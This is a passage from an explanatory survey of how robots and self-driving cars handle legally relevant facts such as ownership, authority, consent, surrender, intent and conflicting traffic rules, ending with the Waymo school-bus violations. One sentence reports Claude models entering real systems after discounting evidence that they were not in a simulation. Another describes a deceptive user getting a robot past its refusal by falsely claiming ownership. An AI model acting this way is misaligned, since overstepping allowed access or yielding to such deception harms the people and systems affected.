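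On the real Baxter, a user called Xuan interrupted the robot with "No Baxter, that's mine!" as it was about to throw away a red object. It then left the other red objects alone too. When a second user, Jake, ordered it to throw away one of Xuan's objects, it refused and apologised. But when Jake claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot threw it away. A deceptive operator like Briggs's could get past the refusal in the same way. If two people both claim an object, the system records them as joint owners, although in law one of them may be wrong. Tan and colleagues leave borrowing, and the separate rights and duties that make up legal ownership, for later work.

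### Watching people and asking them

Because people borrow things, the person holding an object often isn't its owner. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, measured how often this makes simple rules name the wrong owner. They simulated a week in a home with 34 objects and three residents: an office worker, a homemaker and their son, who is at primary school. The table gives the share of objects for which each method named exactly the right owner or owners.

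| Method | Used only by the owner | Sometimes borrowed | Used by several owners | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last user owns it | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.111 | 0.588 |
| The most frequent user owns it | 1.000 | 0.733 | 0.111 | 0.647 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues' method | 0.980 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.988 |

One method for inferring ownership gives a language model the family members' roles, the object's history, and information about nearby and similar objects. The model scores each person as a possible owner. Conformal prediction turns the scores into a set of plausible owners, and the robot asks the family about objects whose ownership is still uncertain.

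Most of the method's accuracy comes from asking questions. Without them, it correctly identified the owners of only 57.4% of the objects, slightly fewer than a rule that assumes the last user is the owner. When it could ask, it used an average of 28.4 questions for 34 objects, nearly as many as if it had asked about every object. It also relied on honest answers. Even so, it sometimes attributed the son's cup to his mother because its guesses about related objects had reinforced one another.

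The method's guarantee is also weaker than Hashimoto and colleagues state. They say the set contains all the true owners at least 80% of the time, but they calibrate it on the highest score among the true owners, which guarantees only that the set contains at least one of them that often. A robot that needs every co-owner's consent could therefore leave somebody out.

A robot could instead watch for longer. In *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026), a four-legged Spot robot recorded who used what in an office, and a language model inferred the owners when somebody asked. Drinking from a mug counts as stronger evidence of ownership than standing near it, and the model may answer "shared" or "unknown". On three hours of sitcom footage, the system answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly. Deleting 40% of its detections lowered this only to 81%, but swapping people's identities in half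 of the observations lowered it to 50%. In a small set of office trials, the robot reached the right object or room in 90 to 100% of runs.

Watching who uses an object cannot settle who legally owns it, however much footage the robot has. An employee may use a company-owned laptop every day for years. Most of this research is aimed at requests such as "bring me my laptop", for which the robot needs to identify the regular user, but to decide whether somebody may sell the laptop, it needs to identify the legal owner.

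### Who may give the order

Authority raises similar problems, because people with and without it can give a command in the same words. Schieman points out that whether a command binds its recipient depends largely on whether the person giving it has the right relationship to them.

A robot that fails to recognise the speaker may obey the wrong person. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior*, a 2019 paper on teaching robots by speech, describes a user who tells a robot to ignore orders from somebody called Rick. The robot keeps a record of who gave each command, and if it knows that Rick is speaking, it answers, "I don't take orders from you". It obeys everyone else, so Rick can still command it if it fails to recognise him. A robot that obeyed only people on a list might instead ignore a stranger shouting at it to stop.

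A robot must know both who gave an order and what that person may order, because most people have authority over some things and not others. A nurse, for example, may tell a robot to fetch a drug but not to change the dose. Briggs and Scheutz's software sets such limits in a simple way, through supervisor and administrator roles. Seven years later, *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) still listed knowledge of who is authorised among the things a robot needs before it accepts an instruction.

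A person with full authority over a robot may still lack authority to permit a particular act. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, discuss a passenger who orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn because the street is empty. They think the taxi should refuse, but that an authorised user should be able to override a refusal made on legal grounds if the user understands that the act breaks a norm and accepts liability. They rule out overrides that would endanger other people.

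This settles who takes the blame, but it does not make the U-turn legal. A parcel's owner can consent to its removal, but nobody in the taxi can consent to the U-turn on behalf of oncoming traffic. In another version of the example, the passenger needs to reach a hospital. Many legal systems excuse some violations in an emergency, so the taxi would also have to judge whether the passenger is telling the truth.

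Software agents can also misjudge the limits of a permission. In September 2026 Anthropic described tests in which its Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation but were mistakenly connected to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and entered real systems.

### Consent that nobody puts into words

Consent can make it lawful to take someone's property, as with a gift, or to hit them, as in a boxing match. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) uses the law of civil wrongs to work out what a robot would have to infer about consent.

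*Actual consent* is a state of mind, and words or gestures are only evidence of it, sometimes very indirect evidence. In one example, a head waiter at an expensive restaurant walks up to a guest and says, "May I?" The guest holds out both arms, and the waiter takes the guest's coat. Neither has mentioned a coat. The same words and gesture would not be evidence that the guest consented to being patted down, although they would be at an airport.

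The law sometimes protects people who act without actual consent. A man in a coffee queue hugs a woman from behind because her clothes and handbag make him think she is his wife. She has not consented, but he may have a defence, called *apparent consent*, if his belief was reasonable. *Presumed consent* applies when someone knows that the other person has not agreed but reasonably believes that they would if asked, as when a bystander breaks a child's arm by pushing the child out of the path of a car. A rare form, *constructive consent*, overrides an open refusal, as when a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. Even actual consent is sometimes no defence. In Massachusetts, it does not excuse an assault with a dangerous weapon.

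Apparent consent depends on whether a mistake was reasonable, and it isn't clear what counts as a reasonable mistake for a robot. The man in the queue had only a glimpse of the woman's back. A robot with a good face recogniser could have waited until she turned round, and a court might expect it to. Sarathy and colleagues also describe a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes a route that brings back a past trauma. The driver could probably claim apparent consent, but a considerate driver would notice the passenger's face and offer another route.

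Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, offer a way to formalise cases like the child and the car. They treat an action as a plan with conditions, $C \Rightarrow A$, meaning "if $C$ holds, do $A$". Somebody who means to cross the road when no car is coming has the plan

$$\text{noCar} \Rightarrow \text{cross}.$$

Pulling this person back from an empty road interferes with their plan and violates their autonomy, but pulling them back from an approaching car does not, because their plan never included crossing in front of one. Hooker and Kim treat informed consent the same way. A patient who agrees that others may stop her under certain conditions has in effect made those conditions part of her plans.

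To apply the formula, the robot still has to infer a person's plan from their movements. Someone who steps off the kerb could have failed to notice the car or could have judged that there is time to cross.

### Recognising surrender

In war, a person's intentions can decide whether it is lawful to kill them. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The protection applies if the attacker recognises, or should have recognised, that the person has given up.

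The philosopher Robert Sparrow examined whether machines could meet this standard in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). The title comes from the film *RoboCop*, in which a police robot orders a man to put down his gun, does not detect that he has obeyed, and shoots him. Sparrow worries that machines may not recognise surrender, because it is an act of communication whose meaning depends on convention and circumstances. A soldier with raised arms may be giving up or signalling to a comrade. A soldier who runs away without a weapon has not surrendered and remains a lawful target.

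Sparrow thinks a weapon's inability to recognise surrender is tolerable if its targets would have had little time to surrender between launch and impact. A missile already in flight can't accept a surrender either. His objection applies to weapons that search for targets on their own for a long time, because more people will have the chance to surrender during the search.

Soldiers can surrender to a machine if a person is watching. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Failaka Island surrendered to an unarmed American drone whose operators saw them on video. A camera image can evidently show enough for a person to recognize surrender, at least in a clear case, so Sparrow's doubt is about whether software can interpret the image.

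Under Article 41, surrender depends on what people express and do, so the robot need not infer whether they are sincere. Faking a surrender in order to attack is a separate violation, called perfidy. A soldier who believes a false surrender may die, whereas a robot can only be damaged, so its designers could have it accept doubtful surrenders that a frightened soldier would not. This doesn't help people whose surrender the robot fails to detect, such as a soldier who drops his rifle behind a wall.

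### Telling civilians from fighters

*Robotic Warfare* (2012), a book chapter by Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, discusses a related problem for robots sent to fight where civilians live. Fighters there often wear no uniform, so soldiers must infer from people's behaviour what they believe, want and feel. A man who runs towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from somebody else. Guarini and Bello point out that people can partly predict others by imagining themselves in the same position, but they doubt that a system could do this without emotions of its own to draw on.

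The argument about emotions now looks weaker than it did in 2012, because software can learn from examples how frightened people behave without being frightened itself. The law also requires less insight into people's minds than the argument suggests. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. According to 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, whether they are doing so depends on the objective purpose of the act, and their state of mind matters only in exceptional cases. The guidance's example is a driver who does not know that the vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb, whom no camera could distinguish from a driver who knows.

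Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether the person is one. A robot can follow this rule by holding its fire, but how often it does so depends on how much doubt its programmers let it ignore.

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, replies that robots should be compared with real soldiers. As Schieman reports, Arkin cites a US Army survey of soldiers returning from Iraq, some of whom tolerated the abuse of civilians. He argues that robots would feel no anger or fear, could judge the risk of collateral harm more cautiously, and might have better sensors. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes further and argues that the rule of law requires us to automate its enforcement as far as possible, because people are biased and get tired. He thinks a machine need only perform its own role in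 the system as well as fallible humans do, just as a detective need not know how to select a jury.

But MacIntosh concedes that perception is the hardest part to automate. He expects it to be easier to program a system that prescribes treatments than one that can see that a patient is in pain. The division of labour does not remove this difficulty, because whichever agent is about to fire must be able to recognise a surrender.

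Arkin's strongest points concern soldiers who know the law and break it. Sparrow, Guarini and Bello worry about machines that would obey the law but misread the scene. Both could be right, in which case robots would commit fewer deliberate atrocities and more mistaken killings. To compare the totals, we would need to know how often soldiers and machines misjudge the same scenes. The survey that Arkin cites measured soldiers' attitudes, so it is little help in estimating how often they overlook signals such as a white flag.

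### Duties that depend on knowledge

The rules in the report's hospital example applied to the actual state of the world, whatever the robot knew. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (2006), Eric Pacuit, Rohit Parikh and Eva Cogan instead argue that duties can depend on what an agent knows. In their example, a doctor named Uma has no duty to treat her neighbour Sam until his daughter Ann tells her he is ill.

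To formalise this, they describe the world as a set of possible histories, or sequences of events. Each person observes only some events, so several histories may look the same to Uma. A person *knows* something if it is true in every history that fits what they have observed. Each history also has a value, and an action is good if all the best continuations of the history so far include it. Uma's obligation to perform an action $a$ that is open to her is then

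$$O_{\text{Uma}}(a) \iff K_{\text{Uma}}\, G(a),$$

where $G(a)$ means "$a$ is good" and $K_{\text{Uma}}$ means "Uma knows that".

Before Ann arrives, Uma's observations fit one history in which Sam is ill and another in which he is well. Treating him is good only if he is ill, so Uma does not know that it is good and has no obligation to treat him. Ann's message rules out the history in which he is well.

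This matches part of what people believe about blame, but a robot designed this way could escape its duties by switching off its camera. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan describe a hospital patient, Mary, who has a heart attack. Unlike Uma, the hospital is obliged to know its patient's condition at all times, so it cannot plead that nobody noticed.

Knowledge in this logic also requires certainty, which a robot's sensors can't provide. If the robot is 99% sure that Sam is ill, he is still well in some possible history, so the formula gives the robot no duty to help. A usable version needs to set the threshold for knowledge below certainty.

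### Defining intent for an algorithm

Whether a robot breaks the law can also depend on its own intention. In US commodities law, for instance, *spoofing* means placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts. An honest trader may place and cancel an identical order without having planned to cancel it. To check in advance whether it would break such a rule, a program needs a definition of intent that it can apply to its own plans.

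Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose a formal definition of intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. The test uses the agent's own probabilities and its utility function, which rates how much it values each outcome.

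Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door in 10 minutes by the path or in 6 minutes across a flower bed, and its utility function counts only minutes. It crosses the flower bed. If both routes took 6 minutes, the robot would have no reason to prefer the flower bed, so it intended to arrive early. If the flowers would be ruined on either route, crossing the bed would still be 4 minutes faster, so the robot did not intend to ruin the flowers.

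It may still deserve blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure this separately, starting from how much the action raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative:

$$\max\big(0,\; P(\text{ruined} \mid \text{bed}) - P(\text{ruined} \mid \text{path})\big)$$

If crossing the bed had a 90% chance of ruining the flowers and taking the path had none, the result is 0.9. This figure is then reduced if taking the path would have been burdensome.

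Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2021) draws on criminal law instead. An algorithm *directly* intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely, since someone who shoots at a distant enemy intends to kill even if the shot will probably miss. Ashton also defines *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the agent did not want but foresaw as almost certain. English courts use a similar idea in murder cases. If the robot had foreseen that it would almost certainly ruin the flowers, it would have obliquely intended the damage, although the damage does not count as intended under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test.

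The difference matters because designers choose what a robot aims at. If they leave flowers, pedestrians' comfort or other people's property out of its utility function, the robot will never aim to harm them. That omission would make it easy to satisfy a law that covered only direct intent.

Both definitions assume that somebody can read the agent's goals and probabilities. This is realistic for a planning program with an explicit utility function, and a robot running one might establish its own intention more easily than anything else in this section. But a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers has no explicit goals to inspect.

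### When ignorance excuses, and when a robot must look

Whether ignorance excuses an illegal act depends on the law. In England, someone who takes an umbrella they honestly believe is theirs does not commit theft. They may still have to pay the owner, because the civil wrong of conversion does not depend on knowing whose property it is. The Theft Act also excuses someone who believes the owner cannot be found by taking reasonable steps, so a finder has good reason to consider what those steps would be.

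Other rules judge people by what they ought to have known, as Article 41 does with the phrase "should be recognized". The formal definitions can accommodate this if we calculate blame from the probabilities the robot would have had if it had looked, instead of its actual ones. Hooker and Kim build a similar standard into their logic, whose basic operator means that an agent would be irrational to deny something. On their account, an agent can violate somebody's autonomy without noticing, if the evidence in front of it left no reasonable room for doubt.

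How hard a robot should look is a question of cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times its size. Looking is a precaution, so the same test can apply to it. If checking costs $c$ and lowers the probability of a loss $L$ from $p$ to $p'$, the robot should check when

$$c < (p - p')\,L.$$

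Suppose a cleaning robot is about to throw away an unlabelled box and estimates a 5% chance that it is somebody's property, worth $200. If asking would prevent half of such mistakes, it would save $0.025 \times 200 = \$5$ on average, far more than a few seconds of somebody's time is worth. This comparison of expected loss with the burden of avoiding it comes from the law of negligence and doesn't fit every rule, since a legislature may forbid an act however great that burden is. It also depends on the robot's own probability estimate, so a robot that is wrongly certain the box is rubbish will see no reason to ask.

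Traffic law avoids most of these questions because many of its offences, like speeding, are strict liability. A driver who did not see a red light has still broken the law, so such rules impose a duty to look without defining it. A robot car therefore doesn't need a theory of its own intentions to follow these rules, but any failure of perception can become an offence. The intentions of others still matter, mainly because they help the car predict what will happen next, and it can get this wrong, for example by mispredicting where a bus is about to go.

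The Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids drivers from leaving the scene of an accident if they know, or should reasonably suspect, that they have hurt somebody or caused damage. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi's software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact and did not infer that a person was under the car. The taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

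## Acting when facts are uncertain or rules conflict

The Cruise taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi responded in a way that would have been sensible after one. Because perception software produces only probabilities, designers have to decide how probable a legal condition must be before the robot acts as if it holds.

### Three policies for an uncertain officer

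When the detector for police officers raises an alarm, the car can stop or drive on. Only 9% of these alarms are correct, because officers so rarely direct traffic.

If the car acts on the most likely description, it drives on, since there is a 91% chance that nobody is directing traffic. This policy suits a reasoner that can only treat facts as true or false, but it doesn't account for how serious each mistake would be. The car would drive on even if there were a 49% chance that an officer was directing traffic.

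Recent simulations suggest that ignoring the less likely possibilities leads to more collisions. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston, 2025) simulated 60 situations at four-way intersections, with noisy sensors, hidden vehicles and drivers who failed to stop. A planner that followed fixed right-of-way rules avoided collisions in 61.7% of runs. Three other planners kept a *belief*, a probability for each possible state of the intersection, and updated it with every observation. They avoided collisions in 93.3% to 98.9% of runs. But they chose correctly between stopping, yielding and going less than 80% of the time, so avoiding a collision seems to have been easier than judging the right of way correctly.

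Manas and Paschke (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*, found a larger gap. A planner that considered only the likeliest prediction of what other drivers would do succeeded in 39.3% of 300 simulated drives and broke a rule in 18.7%. Their own planner, which had to keep a minimum distance under every prediction it received, succeeded in 99.3% and broke no rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the simpler planner had no distance rule, and about a third of its drives ended early, mostly because a calculation took too long. The simulations also tested only uncertainty about other drivers' next moves, with correct sensor information about the present.

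A second policy is to forbid any action whose probability of breaking the law exceeds a limit. Engineers call this a *chance constraint*. With a limit of 1%, the car stops for the possible officer, because driving on has a 9% chance of breaking the law. The limit applies to each decision separately, so the total risk grows with the number of decisions. A car that takes a 1% risk in each of 100 independent decisions has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of at least one violation.

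The car could also weigh expected costs. Suppose that ignoring an officer costs 100 and a needless stop costs 1, and let $p$ be the probability that an officer is there. Driving on then costs $100p$ on average. Stopping costs something only if there is no officer, so its average cost is $1 - p$. The car should stop if

$$100p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{1}{101} \approx 1\%.$$

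More generally, if a violation does harm $C$ and a needless stop does harm $c$, the threshold probability for stopping is $c/(C + c)$. At 9% the car stops, although 91% of these stops will be needless.

The answer depends heavily on how much harm each mistake does. On a freeway, a needless stop could cause a crash from behind. If its harm is set at 20, the threshold rises to $20/120 \approx 17\%$, and the same alarm no longer justifies stopping. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the car acts on the most likely description. Always acting on the most likely description therefore amounts to treating driving past an officer as no worse than stopping for nobody.

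### Whether a duty can have a price

A lawyer might object that drivers must obey an officer's order to stop, however much they would gain by ignoring it. A car that weighs the expected harms of stopping and not stopping might ignore the order for that very reason. If its passenger is late for a flight, a needless stop does more harm, so the car needs stronger evidence of an order before it stops.

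Manas and Paschke raise the same objection on engineering grounds. A planner that treats every requirement as a cost can give up safety for progress. In 50 trials of a difficult left turn, a version of their planner that used only costs always reached its goal, but it broke a rule in 38% of the trials and had a collision in 18%. When they instead required a fixed minimum distance, the planner broke no rules and had no collisions.

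But any limit above zero also allows some violations. A 1% limit leads to the same choice between stopping and driving on as weighting a violation 99 times as heavily as a needless stop. A limit of zero would keep the car parked, because the car can never rule out an officer behind the next truck. Manas and Paschke's fixed distance also allows some violations, because it holds only for the predictions the planner receives and does not protect against a movement that the prediction software rated too unlikely to list. Their planner also still weighed one legal rule against other goals, since it enforced no-passing zones through a heavy penalty.

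The objection is strongest where the robot's own interests enter the calculation. A passenger's hurry can change the result of weighing harms against benefits, but it doesn't change a fixed limit. A designer could remove much of this difference by counting harm to other people and leaving out the passenger's time, though someone would still have to choose the numbers. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) attaches penalties to an agent's traffic rules and also gives the rules different force. In its example, a strict rule bans the agent from rolling through stop signs, while a defeasible rule lets it exceed a speed limit below 55 mph by up to 5 mph.

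### When caution breaks the law

Stopping or driving slowly without need can itself be illegal. In November 2015, police stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. The Los Angeles Times' *A first for Google's self-driving car* (2015) reports that the officer wanted to ask the car's operators how it chose its speed and to teach them about impeding traffic. Nobody got a ticket. Google said it had capped the cars' speed at 25 mph partly to make them seem friendly.

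The police statement quoted in SiliconANGLE (2015) refers to section 22400(a) of the California Vehicle Code, which bans driving so slowly that it impedes traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safe operation, because of a slope, or to comply with the law. In thick fog, 24 mph might have been lawful. A fixed speed cap applies even when there is no hazard, so a car that relies on one can break this law on a clear day.

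Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act similarly forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, or may do so. A car that is unsure whether an officer has told it to stop could therefore break the law by stopping or by driving on. In 2014, when asked about stop signs missing from its maps, Google said that its cars would stay safe even if they missed a sign, because they always watched for other road users. Prakken points out that the resulting behaviour might be too cautious to comply with Article 5.

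Manas and colleagues describe a similar problem at four-way stops. Human drivers expect some assertiveness there, so a car that never edges forward might wait forever, but edging forward too early can be a violation. Even at traffic lights, a car needs some perception to be cautious in the right way. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a simple rule that makes a car stop for any red light within 30 metres. The car would stop in a through lane because of a red arrow meant for the turning lane beside it. To avoid this, it has to work out which light governs which lane, and the paper tests a second rule that does so. The paper also reports that its planner's performance declined only gradually when some of the lights and signs it received were deleted and false ones were added.

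The loss from a needless stop, $c$, must therefore include the chance that stopping is itself an offence. That chance is close to zero on an empty side street, but in the middle lane of a freeway, stopping may carry more legal risk than driving on.

### Which rule wins

Two rules can also require opposite actions, even when the robot knows all the facts. Lawyers have general principles for resolving such conflicts, and Prakken shows how these principles work in Dutch traffic law.

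When two rules conflict, a higher law overrides a lower one. The Road Traffic Act is a statute and ranks above the traffic regulations, so its Article 5 overrides any rule in the regulations whenever following that rule would endanger or impede traffic. A specific rule also overrides a general one. At junctions, drivers must generally give way to traffic from the right, but drivers on an unpaved road must give way to those on a paved road, and everybody must give way to trams.

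The regulations rank officials' directions above signs, and signs above general rules. Traffic lights rank just above signs, but only on who gives way. For example, drivers must not block junctions, but if a police officer orders a car to stop in the middle of one, the order overrides that rule and the car does nothing wrong by stopping there.

These principles don't settle every conflict. Dutch drivers who are reversing, changing lanes or pulling out must give way to all other traffic, which can contradict the general priority rules. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the duty to give way during such manoeuvres prevails. A robot programmed only from the legislation would lack this ranking. Once someone adds it, the robot has to reason with ranked rules, which Prakken considers an essentially solved problem. Defeasible logic is one of the tools for doing so.

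### Rulebooks

When an officer's order overrides the ban on blocking a junction, the car can obey the law completely by following the order. Sometimes, though, two rules both apply and no available action satisfies both. For instance, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, with a double solid line on its left, must either hit the obstacle or cross the line.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method for such cases that they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule $r$ is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed limit of 45 km/h, for example, could be measured by how long the car drives faster than that. If the car has to speed for some good reason, it will then at least do so briefly. A *rulebook* is a set of such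 rules with an order of priority. An outcome $x$ is at least as good as an outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher-ranking } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

In words, $x$ may break a rule more than $y$ does only if $x$ breaks a more important rule less. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying on its side of the line, the car crosses the line to avoid a collision.

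*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) instead gives each norm a weight and chooses the action whose violations have the smallest total weight. Enough minor violations can therefore outweigh a serious one, whereas in a rulebook no number of them can. A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked, so a regulator could fix the most important priorities and let manufacturers decide the rest.

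The right ranking can depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for such planners, gives the example of an ambulance that may rank progress above road rules and drive against traffic, but only while on duty. The ambulance's software must therefore determine whether the ambulance is on duty before choosing a ranking.

Some rule conflicts arise because the planner doesn't plan far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the planner plans only a short way ahead, the car may start to overtake while this is still allowed and reach the sign before it can get back into its lane. The car must then break a rule, and a rulebook can only determine which one. A planner that plans further ahead can avoid the conflict by keeping the car in its lane.

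A robot that breaks only the least important rule can still break the law. Human drivers can sometimes plead necessity, a defence for people who break a rule to prevent greater harm, but a court would not be bound by the manufacturer's ranking of the rules when deciding whether the harm prevented was greater.

### A correct ranking and a wrong fact

Suppose a car has a rule against hitting people or vehicles and a less important rule against crossing the double line. An object lies in the lane ahead, too close for the car to stop. It may be a child or an empty plastic bag, and hitting a bag breaks neither rule.

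| Action | Object | Hits a person or vehicle | Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Child | Yes | No |
| Stay in lane | Bag | No | No |
| Cross the line | Child or bag | No | Yes |

The object is a bag, but the perception software labels it a child. Under the rulebook, crossing the line is better than hitting a child, so the car crosses it. The ranking is right and the planner has applied it correctly, but the car broke the rule about the line unnecessarily, because there was nobody to hit. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic distinguishes the best choice given the agent's beliefs from the best choice given the facts, and here the two differ.

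The mistake is worse if the car has also overlooked an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues note that their double-line example assumes no other road users outside the picture. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) mentions a real case in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

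Wongpiromsarn's paper combines rulebooks with limits on risk. Each rule gets its own measure of risk, such as the average or the worst case, and its own limit $\gamma$. The planner compares actions by how far their risk $\rho$ exceeds the limit:

$$\text{excess risk} = \max(\rho - \gamma,\; 0).$$

All risks below the limit count as equally acceptable, so the next rule in the ranking can decide between them.

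In the example, let the limit for the probability of hitting someone be 0.1%. Suppose the software assigns a 20% probability to the object being a child and a 1% probability to there being an unseen oncoming vehicle. Staying in the lane exceeds the limit by 19.9 percentage points and crossing exceeds it by 0.9, so the car crosses. If better evidence lowers the probability of a child to 0.05%, staying is within the limit, and the car stays in its lane. The planner no longer needs a definite classification of the object as a child or a bag, but it does need roughly correct probabilities. If the software assigns a 99% probability to a bag being a child, the car will still swerve.

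The planner must also finish its calculation in time. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) tested a method for finding the best plan in a simulated highway merge. The rules, in order of importance, were to avoid collisions, not to make the car behind brake hard, to keep a three-second gap, and to drive comfortably. The first plan would have made the car behind brake slightly harder than the limit allowed. The method found a plan that met this limit within a millisecond and reached its final plan within 22 milliseconds. These times exclude the roughly 370 simulations per run used to estimate the plans' risk. A real car would need a much faster way to estimate risk, and the paper suggests a neural network.

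### Looking again, slowing down and asking

A robot can often get more information before it decides. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) describes robots that plan with facts marked true, false or unknown. An action can change the world, reduce the robot's uncertainty, or both. For instance, a robot that needs an empty cup could plan to look inside one before using it. Adding this kind of planning to a rule reasoner is useful because the reasoner would otherwise have to treat an unknown fact as true or false.

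Information has a price, and we can calculate how much it is worth in the officer example. With costs of 100 for a violation and 1 for a needless stop, the best the car can do after one alarm is to stop, at an average cost of 0.91. Suppose it takes a second look whose errors are independent of the first, again with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It stops if there is another alarm and drives on otherwise. Its average cost is now

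$$\underbrace{0.91 \times 0.01 \times 1}_{\text{needless stop}} + \underbrace{0.09 \times 0.01 \times 100}_{\text{missed officer}} \approx 0.10.$$

The second look saves about 0.81, so it is worth taking if the loss it causes is smaller than that. But if a false alarm recurs 90% of the time, as in the earlier example of successive images, the saving drops below 0.001.

Manas and Paschke's planner uses a version of this strategy. If another vehicle is within 9 metres and that vehicle's two most likely movements have similar probabilities, the planner can wait a tenth of a second and check again before deciding. It may wait only if a separate check finds a movement that keeps the car at a safe distance under every prediction. The planner postponed its decision in about a tenth of its steps, and it never failed to yield in 1,031 postponed steps at intersections.

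Slowing down gives the car more time to look and makes a collision less severe, but it can also make a collision more likely, because other people react to it. In Wongpiromsarn's example of a risk-aware rulebook, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. The chance that one of them will step into the road whatever the car does is 0.1%. If the car slows at all, there is a further 0.9% chance that one will step out because they think it is giving way. Slowing gently therefore raises the probability of a collision from 0.1% to 1%. It reduces the impact speed only from 15 m/s to about 13, which is too little to make up for the higher probability.

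The car can avoid the collision entirely by braking hard to a stop or by moving a metre to the side. If the designers accept a 0.1% risk of collision, the best action is to keep going at the same speed, since this breaks no other rule. If they accept only a lower risk, the car must stop or leave its lane, and the limit for the lane-keeping rule determines which. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that slowing down is not always the cautious choice.

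A robot can also ask a person. Driverless taxis do this through *remote assistance*, in which someone elsewhere gives the taxi information or advice. The person's answer is more useful than another image of the same scene because people usually make different mistakes from the camera. But the answer can still be wrong, as it was when a taxi asked a remote assistant about a school bus.

Suppose that after the first alarm the car asks a person who gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. This saves about 0.41, half as much as the independent second look, and it probably takes longer. Asking is useful only if the answer could change what the robot does. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, asking saves nothing, because even after the answer "no officer", the probability of an officer is still 1.1%, just above the threshold of 1/101, so the car should stop either way.

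This calculation also assumes that the person is trying to help. The operator in Briggs's soda-can room would lie whenever a lie would get the robot to knock down the red tower, so the robot can't treat the operator's false answers as random errors. Asking takes time, and a car that waits for an answer in a live lane may already be impeding traffic.

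## A worked case: driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Texas law gives drivers little discretion around stopped school buses. Under the Texas Transportation Code, traffic from both directions must wait for a bus with active signals until the bus moves, its driver signals permission or the signal goes off. All 50 US states have a similar law, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Education Week (2026) notes that these laws treat four-lane roads and roads with medians differently from state to state, so a car that works in several states needs several versions of the rule.

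Waymo's driverless taxis broke these laws dozens of times from 2025 on. The violations are unusually well documented because bus cameras filmed many of them and two federal agencies asked for explanations, so it is possible, at least in some cases, to tell which step between the sensors and the brakes went wrong.

### Atlanta, September 2025

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and students were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, turned left and drove along its whole left side, past the stop arm. On the way it passed close to the students and to the crossing control arm, a safety bar that swings out from the front of the bus.

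Waymo said that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and the stop sign were not visible. If so, the failure began with the sensors, because the software could not recognise signals that the cameras had not recorded. But this explains the approach better than the rest of the manoeuvre, since the stop sign is on the left side of the bus and presumably came into view before the car drove past it.

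Even from the side street, the car had indirect evidence about the signal. A school bus that is stopped while students get off very probably has its lights on. A car that made this inference would have waited, or at least looked again from a better angle before passing.

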